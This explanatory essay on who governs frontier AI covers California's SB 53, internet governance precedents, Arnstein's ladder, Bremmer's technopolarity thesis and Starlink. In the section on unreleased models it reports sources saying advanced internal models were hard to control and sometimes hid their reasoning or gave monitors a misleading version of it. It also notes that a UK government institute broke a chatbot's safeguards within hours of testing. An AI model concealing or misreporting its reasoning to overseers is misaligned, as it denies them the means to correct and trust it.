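# Who should write the rules for frontier AI: governments, companies, civil society and academics, and the claim that the world is already technopolar

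## Who makes the rules for frontier AI, and who wants a part in making them?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A single model can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks. A handful of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Governments have begun to write rules for them, and the companies write many of their own. Campaign groups, trade unions, academics and independent critics also want a part in writing the rules, and people disagree sharply about how large that part should be.

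California's SB 53, a state law of September 2025 reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Computing power is a crude stand-in for capability, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. From 2027 a state department must review these definitions every year, with input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. The list is open-ended, so the department may also consult campaign groups or unions, though the law does not name them.

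### The instruments

Five kinds of instrument govern frontier AI, and they differ mostly in what happens to a company that ignores them.

Laws bind companies whether or not they agree. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. The European Union has its AI Act.

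Technical standards are detailed specifications that expert bodies write and companies adopt, sometimes because a law refers to them. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by companies that no law enforces. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. Summit declarations are the equivalent for states. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm, but they took on no enforceable duty. Companies also write their own policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and the company can change the policy at any time.

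Rules can move from one of these categories to another. Safety frameworks began as company policy, became a shared promise in Seoul, and are now a legal duty in California, where legislators found that the major developers had already adopted them voluntarily but that not all reported consistently enough. Even with a statute, it is hard to say who makes the rules, because the state requires each company to have a framework, publish it and follow it, but the company still writes most of the contents, including the risk thresholds.

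### Governments, companies and everyone else

Governments have the legal authority to fine a company, demand information from it or order its product off the market. In November 2026, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The Commission had to ask because the companies, which control the technology, had the answers. They have the models, run most of the tests and usually learn first when something goes wrong. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 as a bargain based on this imbalance. The state trusts companies, which have much of the relevant expertise, to design their own risk practices, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims.

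The others with a claim to take part are civil society, academics and independent critics, called "outside groups" here. They bring independent knowledge or the perspective of people affected by the technology. They cannot force anyone to act, and they can rarely examine a model's inner workings unless a company lets them.

Civil society, academics and critics are distinct groups. Civil society means organised groups outside government and business, such as NGOs, trade unions and campaign groups, which speak for a membership or a cause. Academics answer to the standards of their disciplines and to whoever funds their research. Critics are individuals, often writers or former employees of the companies, who may represent only themselves. That leaves them free to say awkward things, but it also makes them easy not to invite.

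Outside groups that want stricter governance of AI can have agendas that barely overlap. At a UN forum in Geneva in July 2026, the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of civil society organisations, pressed for community internet connections, gender equality, human rights and environmental sustainability, according to its *Pushing for grounded and inclusive action at the WSIS Forum* (2026). Four months later, three other non-profits and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders about loss of control and dangerous cyberattack capabilities, according to Uuk's summary of the letter. A government could meet all of either group's demands without meeting any of the other's.

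Some groups also have more access to rule-making than others. Nyaaba, Bugri and colleagues (2026), in *Education-Centered Critical Policy Analysis of AI*, cite research on national AI strategies in which officials, industry and academics were more visible than civil society or the people who would use the systems. So it matters which "stakeholders" a government means when it reports hearing from them. People also move between these groups. Among the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has gone to the California office that receives the incident reports.

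### The internet precedent

Most of the vocabulary in this debate comes from an earlier argument among states about who should take part in governing a technology that private bodies run. In multilateral governance, only states negotiate and decide the rules. In multistakeholder governance, states, companies and outside groups all have a recognised role, though not always an equal one.

Before a 2005 UN summit in Tunis, the Secretary-General set up a Working Group on Internet Governance to define the subject and work out the roles of governments, business and civil society. States adopted the group's definition at the summit as part of the Tunis Agenda, which is available in full in ITU's *World Summit on the Information Society* archive. The Agenda defines internet governance as the development and application of shared principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures by governments,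 the private sector and civil society "in their respective roles".

Those last four words matter most. In the next paragraph of the Agenda, the states kept policy authority over public issues as their sovereign right. They gave the private sector an important role in technical and economic matters, and civil society one "especially at community level". Academics got no category of their own, only thanks for their contribution within the other groups. The Agenda also called for management of the internet that was "multilateral" and fully involved everyone else. ITU (2013), the UN's telecommunications agency, described the summit as having recognised the multistakeholder model as the global one. That is one reading of a compromise, and a government that wanted states in charge could cite the same pages to support its view.

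People applied this formula in very different ways. The Internet Governance Forum, created by the Tunis Agenda, is open to all, and its mandate is mainly to discuss and, where appropriate, recommend. The states gave it no oversight function and made its process non-binding. By contrast, ICANN, a non-profit corporation founded in California in 1998, coordinates the internet's domain names and makes decisions that have real effect. Its board includes people from business, the technical community and user groups, while governments mostly advise through a committee. In 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, Brazil hosted a meeting called NETmundial, where governments, companies, civil society and academics worked on a common text and took turns at separate microphones. The resulting statement was non-binding, and net neutrality, which many campaigners had come for,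 was left for later discussion.

So there are precedents for open forums with no power to decide, for shared decisions over a narrow technical resource, and for shared drafting of a non-binding text. It is doubtful how far they apply to AI. The internet grew out of a research network with open protocols, and outsiders had helped build it before anyone asked who should govern it, whereas a frontier model is one company's property from the first day of training. States are now trying an open forum for AI too, with a UN Global Dialogue that first met in July 2026.

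### Arnstein's ladder and the four degrees of influence

"Multistakeholder" describes who takes part, but not how much power they have. The standard tool for assessing that power comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme to rebuild poor neighbourhoods, and in 1969 she published *Ladder of Citizen Participation*, a scale of how much power residents had over the plans. She distinguished the "empty ritual" of taking part from the power to change the result. Her eight rungs, from the bottom, are manipulation, therapy, informing, consultation, placation, partnership, delegated power and citizen control. She classed the first two as non-participation and the next three as tokenism. In placation, residents may advise as much as they like, but officials keep the right to decide.

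Philadelphia was her example of partnership. The city wrote an application for federal money of more than 400 pages and hastily called a meeting for residents to endorse it. The residents threatened to protest, won two weeks to review the document, and wrote their own section on participation, which the city adopted word for word. They got five of eleven seats on the policy committee, money for their own staff, and a veto over what went to the city council, though federal law gave the council the final say. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities reached any significant sharing of power, and all but one of those did so only after angry demands from residents.

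Adjusting the ladder for rule-making leaves four degrees of influence. The two lowest rungs drop out because they give no influence. Consultation and placation can merge, since officials may ignore what they hear in both. Drafting should have its own degree, because many clauses of a law or declaration never face a separate vote, so whoever writes them often determines the final text.

| Degree of influence | What the participant can do | Nearest rungs |
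|---|---|---|
| Informed | Learn what others plan or have decided | Informing |
| Consulted | Give views that the decision-makers may ignore | Consultation, placation |
| Sharing in the drafting | Write or amend the text before the decision | Between placation and partnership |
| Sharing in the decision | Vote, veto or withhold a consent that the others need | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control |

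A seat on the EU's Advisory Forum, for instance, counts as consultation. The forum's 174 selected members advise on how to apply the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* page. Three advocacy groups were much closer to the drafting of the California Legislature's *SB 53*. An analysis of the bill lists them as its "source", meaning the organisations that brought the proposal to a legislator, although the label does not show which clauses came from them.

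Arnstein knew her scale was rough. She wrote that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless were a single bloc. Outside groups in AI are not a single bloc either, since one organisation may help write a text that another never sees.

Colombia's consultation on a national AI roadmap shows why attendance is a poor measure of influence. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) reconstructs what happened. In January 2024 the science ministry asked the public to comment on a draft it had published two days earlier. The consultation lasted just over a week, and 73 people replied, 42 of them from academia and three from civil society organisations. Six days after the deadline, the ministry released the final roadmap, with the draft's structure and content intact and no changes marked as coming from the public. Officials told the researchers that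 they had analysed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones, and perhaps some small edits did go in. But the ministry had already consulted academics, industry leaders and other selected parties before the public saw the draft, and anyone outside government who shaped the roadmap probably did so then.

*The urban right to AI* (2026) places many "participatory" AI projects in the tokenistic middle of Arnstein's ladder. These include user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports that give people no enforceable right to influence the outcome.

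### Regulatory capture and the two disputes

Companies can have too much influence over the rules, just as outside groups can have too little. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators favour the regulated industry over the public interest. In 1971 the economist George Stigler made the classic argument that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture can be as crude as bribery, but a regulator may also come to depend on the industry for information, or for its officials' next jobs, and end up seeing problems as the industry sees them.

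Regulatory capture is much easier to allege than to prove, because proving it requires an independent idea of what the public interest called for, and people disagree about that. A company's taking part in rulemaking, or liking the resulting rule, does not amount to capture. Capture is an obvious concern in frontier AI because so much of what regulators know comes from the companies they regulate.

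People disagree about whether governments and AI companies should write the rules by themselves or whether civil society, academics and critics should have a part, and to which of the four degrees. They also disagree about how much power the companies have. The political scientist Ian Bremmer argues that the largest technology companies now rival states in geopolitical influence, a condition he calls technopolarity.

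Whether the world is already technopolar affects who should help make the rules. If Bremmer is right that it is, a treaty among states alone would leave out the parties able to carry it out, so companies need to take part for the rules to work. Citizens' elected governments would also no longer control frontier AI, which strengthens the case for giving outside groups their own say. If he is wrong and governments can still make companies obey, then voters in a democracy are already represented, and outside groups have to explain what they add. Neither inference is conclusive. Someone who thinks states have grown too weak might reasonably want to strengthen them before giving anyone else a part in making the rules.

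## What does it mean to call the world technopolar?

Scholars of international relations describe a period by how many great powers, or poles, it has. A pole is a state so much stronger than most others, in military power and wealth, that every other state has to plan around it. A system with one pole is unipolar, with two bipolar, and with three or more multipolar. Europe before 1914 was multipolar and the Cold War was bipolar. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States was the only pole. Theorists expect the number of poles to affect how states behave. Kenneth Waltz, the best known of them, argued in 1979 that a world with two poles is more stable than one with several, because each knows which rival to watch and neither depends much on allies who might defect.

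The analysts discussed here all count states as the poles of world power, but they disagree about how many poles there are today. Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, says the world is bipolar now and might become truly multipolar in a decade or so if India keeps rising. Bekkevold (2023), in *No, the World Is Not Multipolar*, also rejects the popular idea of many emerging power centres. Others think the United States is still alone at the top.

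The same method gives two poles for AI, the United States and China. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal credits the United States with forty notable models in 2024, China with fifteen and Europe with three. The United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing-cluster performance in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. But private companies own the leading American models. By Segal's figures, private investment in AI in the United States passed $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Adding OpenAI's and Google's models to America's total makes sense only if Washington can direct them when it needs to. In his claim about technopolarity, Bremmer in effect doubts that it can.

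### The 2021 claim: sovereignty over digital space

Bremmer, who founded the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, introduced the idea in October 2021 in "The Technopolar Moment", an essay for the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. He proposed thinking of the biggest technology companies as "similar to states", in a passage quoted in Axios' *Treating tech giants as nation-states* (2021).

Bremmer's main reason for calling the world technopolar was that technology companies exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space. A platform's owner writes the rules, designs the algorithms and holds the data. In *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order*, Bremmer (2021) said he had never thought of oil companies or banks this way, because they operate on territory that some government regulates, however badly. In the essay excerpted in Democracy Digest's *A 'Technopolar Moment'?*, he added that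 technology companies supply more and more of the digital and physical products that a modern society depends on. In China, for example, Alibaba and Tencent dominated payments, social media, e-commerce and logistics.

Bremmer's main example was the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook and Twitter removed a sitting president from their platforms, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that rioters had used to organise, while Congress and the courts did nothing comparable. He also cited the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian hackers got into American government agencies, and credited Microsoft rather than the National Security Agency with finding them. The security firm FireEye raised the alarm first, but his point still holds because FireEye was also a private company.

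Companies have held political power before. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Bremmer acknowledged the East India Company, Exxon and the German chemicals firm IG Farben, but maintained that all of them operated in physical space and through governments that stayed at least nominally in charge. That understates the power of the East India Company, which had its own army and taxed Bengal, so corporate sovereignty is older than Bremmer allowed. Sovereignty without territory or soldiers is new, though "sovereignty" may no longer be the right word for it.

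Bremmer wanted a vocabulary for technology companies like the one political scientists use to sort governments into democracies, autocracies and mixtures of the two. He sorted the companies by what they want from states and linked each type to a future.

| Type | What it wants from states | Bremmer's examples in 2021 | The future if it prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Globalist | To be left alone to sell everywhere | Apple, Tencent | A global digital market with no US–China technology cold war, and an influential Europe because it writes the most careful rules |
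| National champion | A close partnership with its home government | Microsoft, Huawei, Amazon to a degree | A technology cold war in which other countries must align with one side |
| Techno-utopian | For the state to stop mattering | Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; some of Elon Musk's and Mark Zuckerberg's projects | Weaker central banks and governments, with companies providing public goods or nobody doing so |

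The techno-utopian examples are people rather than companies, because a founder's ambitions put a company in that category. Bremmer did not say which future would win. He also conceded that corporations exist because state law creates them, and that their servers, money and staff are on territory that states control. So states had ways to influence the companies, he wrote, and the companies' rise was partly a policy choice.

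### AI in 2023 and the hybrid outcome of 2025

*The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) extended the technopolar claim to AI. It concluded that AI companies should take part in negotiations between states, and Suleyman was then running one such company, Inflection. Bremmer and Suleyman argued that outside China a handful of companies decided what AI models could do, who could use them and where, and that only those companies understood most of what they were building. In their view, governments would find it almost impossible to write relevant rules at a reasonable pace, and might never catch up if they did not do so soon. They accepted that cheap, openly available models might spread the power to many smaller players, but expected the AI revolution to happen outside government either way.

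The term's definition also broadened that summer. Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) uses the word for an emerging order in which the largest technology companies rival states as "the primary players in international affairs", and power rests on data, algorithms and servers rather than territory and armies. GZERO Media, Bremmer's own media company, was more cautious when it presented his video series on AI, saying the world was not yet fully technopolar.

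In *The Technopolar Paradox*, his second *Foreign Affairs* essay on the subject, Bremmer (2025) concluded that none of his three futures had arrived by May 2025. He wrote that tariffs and export controls had hurt globalists such as Apple, which needed open markets and cross-border supply chains, while national champions such as Microsoft and Palantir were thriving on their ties to Washington. Some of the techno-utopians now aimed to capture the state rather than escape it. Musk spent nearly $300 million helping to elect Donald Trump and a Republican Congress, and then led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut staff and gained access to data across federal agencies. He kept his companies while he led it.

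The result was a hybrid order, with a technopolar United States, where a few companies and their leaders shaped national policy, and a China where the state had total control of its technology sector. Bremmer expected most advanced economies to align with the American model and much of the global South to prefer the Chinese one. Europe had regulatory ambitions but few technology giants. He wrote that the likely outcome was "not a fully technopolar world". In GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, his summary of the essay, he said the pressing question was now whether open societies could survive the fusion of state and technology power.

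This is a bigger change than it looks. In 2021 the companies were powerful because they ruled a space that governments could not reach. By 2025 the most powerful of their owners had gained influence inside a government, and there would have been little reason to spend $300 million capturing an institution that was losing its power. Bremmer himself observed that AI, aerospace and other frontier technologies need state backing to grow. His two poles are also the two states that Drezner counts. A sceptic could accept everything in the 2025 essay, call the world bipolar, and treat "technopolar" as a description of American domestic politics.

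Bremmer replies that it matters abroad who directs a pole. He argued that foreign governments hesitate to regulate American technology companies partly because Washington might retaliate on the companies' behalf. This hesitation does affect world politics, but it depends on Washington's power as well as the companies'.

### The argument as premises

Taken out of the essays, the core argument is short:

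1. A few companies control a domain that matters, first digital space and now frontier AI.
2. States cannot take control of that domain in time.
3. Whoever controls such a domain is a geopolitical actor.

It follows that these companies are geopolitical actors, and an account of world politics that includes only states leaves something out.

The claim that companies control frontier AI is plausible today, but it depends on only a few companies being able to build it. Experts disagree about whether that will last. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a survey, published in July 2026, of more than 350 people with knowledge of AI, security and governance. For 2035, 46 percent expected two or three actors to be able to build frontier models, while 54 percent expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other actors.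 Only one in ten chose a score near the middle. If the 54 percent are right, a handful of companies won't control frontier AI, though governments might not control it either.

The technopolar argument depends mostly on the claim that states cannot act in time, which is also the easiest part to attack. Bremmer and Suleyman pointed out that the EU needed a decade or more to regulate earlier digital technologies, and that AI moves faster. But the claim doesn't distinguish between governments that are unable to act and governments that have chosen not to. China forced Alibaba's Jack Ma out of public prominence after 2020 and made its whole technology sector comply with the state's demands. When Bremmer said in an interview with Marketplace (2021) that "we" lack the institutions to regulate this space, the presenter offered China as a country that could. If China is an exception, the claim is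 about the political institutions of particular countries, which can change, rather than the nature of the technology.

A government also does not have to understand a model to control the company that owns it. It can withhold chips or shut a data centre, and Bremmer and Suleyman recommended monitoring both. They added that such controls become less effective after training, because a finished model runs on far fewer chips and is easy to copy. That argument is strong for models that anyone can download, but much weaker for a model that a company keeps on servers in its home country. In June 2026, Washington temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's frontier models, as Fried of the Hudson Institute recounts.

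The last premise is close to a definition, and it supports only the modest conclusion that companies are geopolitical actors. To conclude that the order is technopolar, Bremmer also has to show that digital power matters about as much as armies, territory and money, or soon will. He has mostly asserted this. In an explainer for GZERO Media he divided the world into a security order led by the United States, an economic order with no single leader, and a digital order that "isn't quite here yet". Under that division, companies could dominate the digital order completely without making the world as a whole technopolar.

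### Influence, override and displacement

People who argue about technopolarity are often arguing about different claims, so it helps to name each claim separately and ask what would count as evidence for it.

| Claim | Would confirm it | Would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Influence: companies have a large effect on relations between states | Wars, elections or policies that would have gone differently had a company chosen differently | Governments acting the same way whatever the companies do |
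| Override: companies can decide matters of war, security or law against a state's wishes | A government with authority over a company makes a clear demand, uses its powers and still loses | Companies giving way whenever a determined government insists |
| Displacement: companies have replaced states as the main powers | Companies that keep their position without any state's courts, licences or protection | Companies that still seek a state's backing and suffer when they lose it |

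The influence claim is almost certainly true, but it was also true of Exxon, so it hardly justifies a new word. The displacement claim fits badly with Bremmer's 2025 account of technology leaders competing for favour in Washington. The override claim is the most interesting of the three because it would mark a real change if it held widely, and it can be tested against specific cases.

Those cases differ in how clearly a company overrode a government. It is easier for a company to refuse a foreign government than its own, and a company that acts while governments stay silent has not overridden anybody. The removal of Trump's accounts in January 2021 falls somewhere in between. He surely objected, but a president has no legal power to order a private website to publish him, and no court or legislature had told the companies to keep him. Musk's refusal to extend Starlink satellite coverage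 for a Ukrainian attack near Crimea comes closer to overriding a government, since both Ukraine and the Pentagon had asked for the coverage.

Bremmer has moved between the three claims. In 2021 he claimed influence without qualification, but override only in digital space. *The next great game*, published by GZERO Media that December, says tech companies hold "final authority" there. He wrote that displacement was one possible future but not inevitable.

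By 2023 he had extended the idea of override to AI. In a Marketplace interview that June, *Forget the U.S. and China*, he said there was "no question" that governments were not the decision-makers in digital space, including in cybersecurity and the digital economy. Two months later he and Suleyman predicted that a few private businesses would largely determine AI's course for at least the next few years, whatever policymakers did in Brussels or Washington. In their view, AI threatened the status of states as the world's primary geopolitical actors but had not yet ended it.

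In 2025 Bremmer still held the override claim and used Starlink to extend it to the physical world, but he confined it largely to American companies and rejected displacement. In a video from August, *Lack of AI governance is a real threat*, Bremmer (2026) makes a different complaint, that almost nobody is governing AI. That could be true even if the companies would obey the first government that tried. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, goes further and says that private firms, rather than states, are writing the rules of the AI era.

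Critics have mostly attacked the idea that companies will displace states. World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won't Run the World* describes Bremmer as believing that technology companies are becoming the dominant players and will soon outgrow government control. Stephen Walt of Harvard, excerpted in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021), expected states to prevail. Bremmer never quite made the claim they reject, but he invited that reading with phrases such as "primary players" and with the word "technopolar", which parallels "unipolar" and "bipolar".

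### Neighbouring ideas

Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, offered an older way to describe much of what Bremmer noticed. In *States and Markets* (1988), she distinguished relational power, the ability to get another party to do something it otherwise would not, from structural power, the ability to shape the framework within which everyone else has to choose. She located structural power in security, production, finance and knowledge, and thought that companies as well as states could hold it. A cloud provider whose customers must all accept its technical choices has structural power in her sense, even if it obeys every law. Strange's concept therefore covers the influence claim without requiring companies to be sovereign or to compete with states.

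Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, gives governments the central role. Her *Digital Empires* (2023) describes three regulatory models that compete for influence over the rest of the world: an American one driven by markets, a Chinese one driven by the state and a European one driven by rights. Companies fight governments in her account too, but the empires are jurisdictions. She disagrees with Bremmer most sharply over Europe. Bradford counts it as an empire because it writes rules that others follow, whereas Bremmer in 2025 saw it as stuck between two poles because it lacked companies. If an American AI company changes its product worldwide to satisfy Brussels, that supports Bradford's view.

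Techno-feudalism is a theory about the economy. Yanis Varoufakis, the economist and former Greek finance minister, argues that the owners of digital platforms now make their money mainly from rent, as feudal lords did, by charging other businesses for access to customers and profiting from data that users supply for free. He is describing a relation between owners and the people who depend on them, which could exist under a very strong state, so high platform fees are weak evidence of technopolarity. The word has also become a political insult. In his 2025 essay, Bremmer mentions the Trump ally Steve Bannon denouncing Musk and his peers as "technofeudal" globalists.

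The closest rival to Bremmer's account is *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a set of essays in the *Review of International Studies* that asks whether the power lies with individual owners rather than with their companies. Maha Rafi Atal, who convened the discussion, notes that technology firms commonly give founders extra shareholder votes, which let them pursue political aims at the expense of profit. She argues that these owners want to use the state, whatever they say about escaping it. Even their plans for private government tend to need official help. In 2021 the governor of Nevada proposed letting technology companies set their own taxes and run their own courts if they bought 78 square miles of land and invested $1 billion. He soon backed down after a public backlash.

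The contributors disagree about how independent the owners are. Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler argue that Washington is enlisting technology companies in its rivalry with China, and describe the leading owners as "anything but independent" of the American state. Alina Utrata sees a newer kind of power in running computer systems that governments rely on, because the operator can switch them off without persuading any official. Erin Lockwood shows how personal power can combine with a state's. While Musk led DOGE, the American ambassador to the Gambia pressed a minister there to license Starlink, implicitly threatening cuts to foreign aid. Yet Musk's position was fragile. Protesters targeted Tesla's sales and share price to put pressure on him, and within days of leaving the government at the end of May 2025 he was feuding publicly with Trump. Drezner adds that the biggest companies lose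 their rank much faster than the biggest economies do.

The Gambian case is poor evidence that companies are displacing states, since the pressure came from an American ambassador and American aid. It fits Atal and colleagues' account better than Bremmer's 2021 theory. The case also matters for proposals to have AI companies help write the rules, because a seat for a company whose founder holds the controlling votes is in practice a seat for that founder. A company with many shareholders and no controlling founder, such as Microsoft, would send someone its board can replace.

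## What can AI companies decide that governments cannot?

A government can ban a frontier model, but no government today makes one. A few companies therefore make the early decisions about what to train, what to release, which abilities to hold back and who may try a new model first.

### Training and release

The best-known case is Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model was so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from the public and let selected organisations test it through Project Glasswing. In September, OpenAI promised to release its model Astra broadly but to limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

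AI companies keep some models for internal use. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and generating data, but that the company had no plans to sell. Anthropic called this routine, since it trains many exploratory versions that it never intends to release. By November, the gap between internal and public models seriously worried the people building them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control them in internal tests. Outsiders have seen a little of what such models can do. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

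Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house permanently, and whether to train new ones at all. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. A company can still benefit from a model it keeps in-house, because a model that writes code and generates data helps build the next one.

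This control may not last long for any given capability. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that one company's restraint works only until someone else builds the same thing. It cites Stanford figures showing the best closed model only 3.3 percent ahead of the best open one on a popular leaderboard. The real lead is probably larger, since the leaderboard doesn't include unreleased models.

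### Knowledge of what the models can do

Even a government that tests models itself depends on their developers. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is about as good as public testing gets. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from the *New York Times*, reports that its staff found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested and broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. So a state with skilled staff can find problems that a company missed. But the institute has no regulatory power, and the companies do not tell its researchers how they train the leading models.

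Segal argues that this gap leaves governments exposed to sudden jumps in capability and to weaknesses they don't know about. The companies also see how people use their models, the sort of information intelligence agencies used to gather. Newman cites a threat report from September 2026 in which Anthropic said it had disrupted an Iranian plot to use Claude against US Navy warships. Anthropic spotted the activity, acted on it and decided what to tell the public.

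From August 2026, companies must answer the European Commission's requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen described these duties to a member of the European Parliament, Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. But the AI Act mainly governs models that companies put on the European market, so it is uncertain how far the Commission's legal right to information and access extends to models that only the developer's own staff can use.

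Governments sometimes choose to withhold information from the public. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, asks the White House about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American testing body, had orders to stop publishing its findings. Companies know more than governments do, but they don't know everything about their own products and may not know enough. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a misleading version of it.

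### Money, computing power and staff

Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, had $11.0 million for the whole year, an amount Anthropic took in about every 86 minutes. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows a request to raise CAISI's funding to $28.0 million in the next fiscal year. Jay Obernolte, a congressman who wants to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

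Britain spends more. Its AI Security Institute lists funding of £66 million a year (about $88 million), still less than half a day of Anthropic's revenue. The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing. Anthropic's November filing listed $895.4 billion in commitments to buy computing, roughly 450 times as much, though the company will spend that money over many years and must use most of the computing to serve its customers.

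Public bodies also have trouble hiring. The British institute pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and many of its staff gave up company pay packages worth millions. The EU's AI Office had more than 140 employees in mid-2026, just over 40 of them in its safety unit. The advocacy group Pour Demain judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and called for at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

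These ratios make governments look weaker than they are. Testing a model costs far less than training one, so a regulator does not need a budget as large as the company's. CAISI is also only a small part of the US government. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave instructions on AI to, among others, the National Security Agency, which has far more money and staff than CAISI.

The gap matters more for a government that wants to build frontier AI itself. Segal points out that public money drove the early work on nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. Washington therefore understood those technologies from the start and owned much of what came out of them, whereas it is mostly a customer for frontier AI. He quotes OpenAI researchers who thought it plausible in February 2026 that private spending on advanced AI exceeded the military research budgets of nearly every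 country.

Newman compares companies with economies, noting that Nvidia's market value is just below Germany's annual output and just above Japan's. The comparison is weak because market value is the price of all the profits investors expect from a company in future, whereas annual output is what a country produces in one year. Unlike the two countries' governments, Nvidia also can't collect taxes.

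### Infrastructure and the Starlink case

A company that runs a service a state already relies on has more immediate power, because it can take the service away. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Dependence on security software can also cause unintended damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines in hospitals, airports and government offices.

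Bremmer and many others rely on the example of Starlink, the satellite internet network run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, SpaceX sent terminals that kept the country connected while its own networks were under attack. Private donations and a contract with the American foreign aid agency paid for the service, according to SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'* (2023). Ukrainian troops came to depend on it for flying drones and aiming artillery, but SpaceX kept control of where it worked.

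According to Bremmer (2025), Musk refused to extend Starlink coverage to Russian-occupied Crimea for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet, although the Pentagon backed Ukraine's request. Walter Isaacson had written in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk ordered Starlink to disable coverage in Crimea (The Asian Age, 2025, reprinting a Reuters investigation). Isaacson soon corrected himself. The Ukrainians had wrongly thought that coverage reached Crimea, and Musk turned down their request to switch it on. He feared that the attack would be a "mini-Pearl Harbor" and lead to a much larger war.

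Bremmer is right that Musk refused to activate Starlink around Crimea rather than cutting off existing coverage. It is less clear that Musk defied his own government. He said in September 2023 that American sanctions prevented him from activating Starlink there without Washington's approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from President Biden but never received one. Musk had good reason to put it that way. Even so, Bremmer's account describes only a Pentagon official pleading Ukraine's case, which is quite different from a presidential order.

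In July 2025, Reuters reported a separate and more serious episode. Three people familiar with the matter said that in September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, Musk told a senior SpaceX engineer to cut Starlink coverage over part of the Kherson region. The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* places the outage near Beryslav, where Ukrainian forces were trying to encircle Russian troops. Surveillance drones went dark and long-range artillery units struggled to aim, according to Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025). Panicked Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon, which could tell them very little.

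*Musk switched off Starlink during Ukrainian counteroffensive in Kherson Oblast in 2022* (Mishchenko, 2025) reports that Musk apparently ordered the shutdown because he feared Russia would respond to a Ukrainian advance with nuclear weapons. Musk has repeatedly denied giving the order, and SpaceX called the Reuters reporting "inaccurate", according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua.

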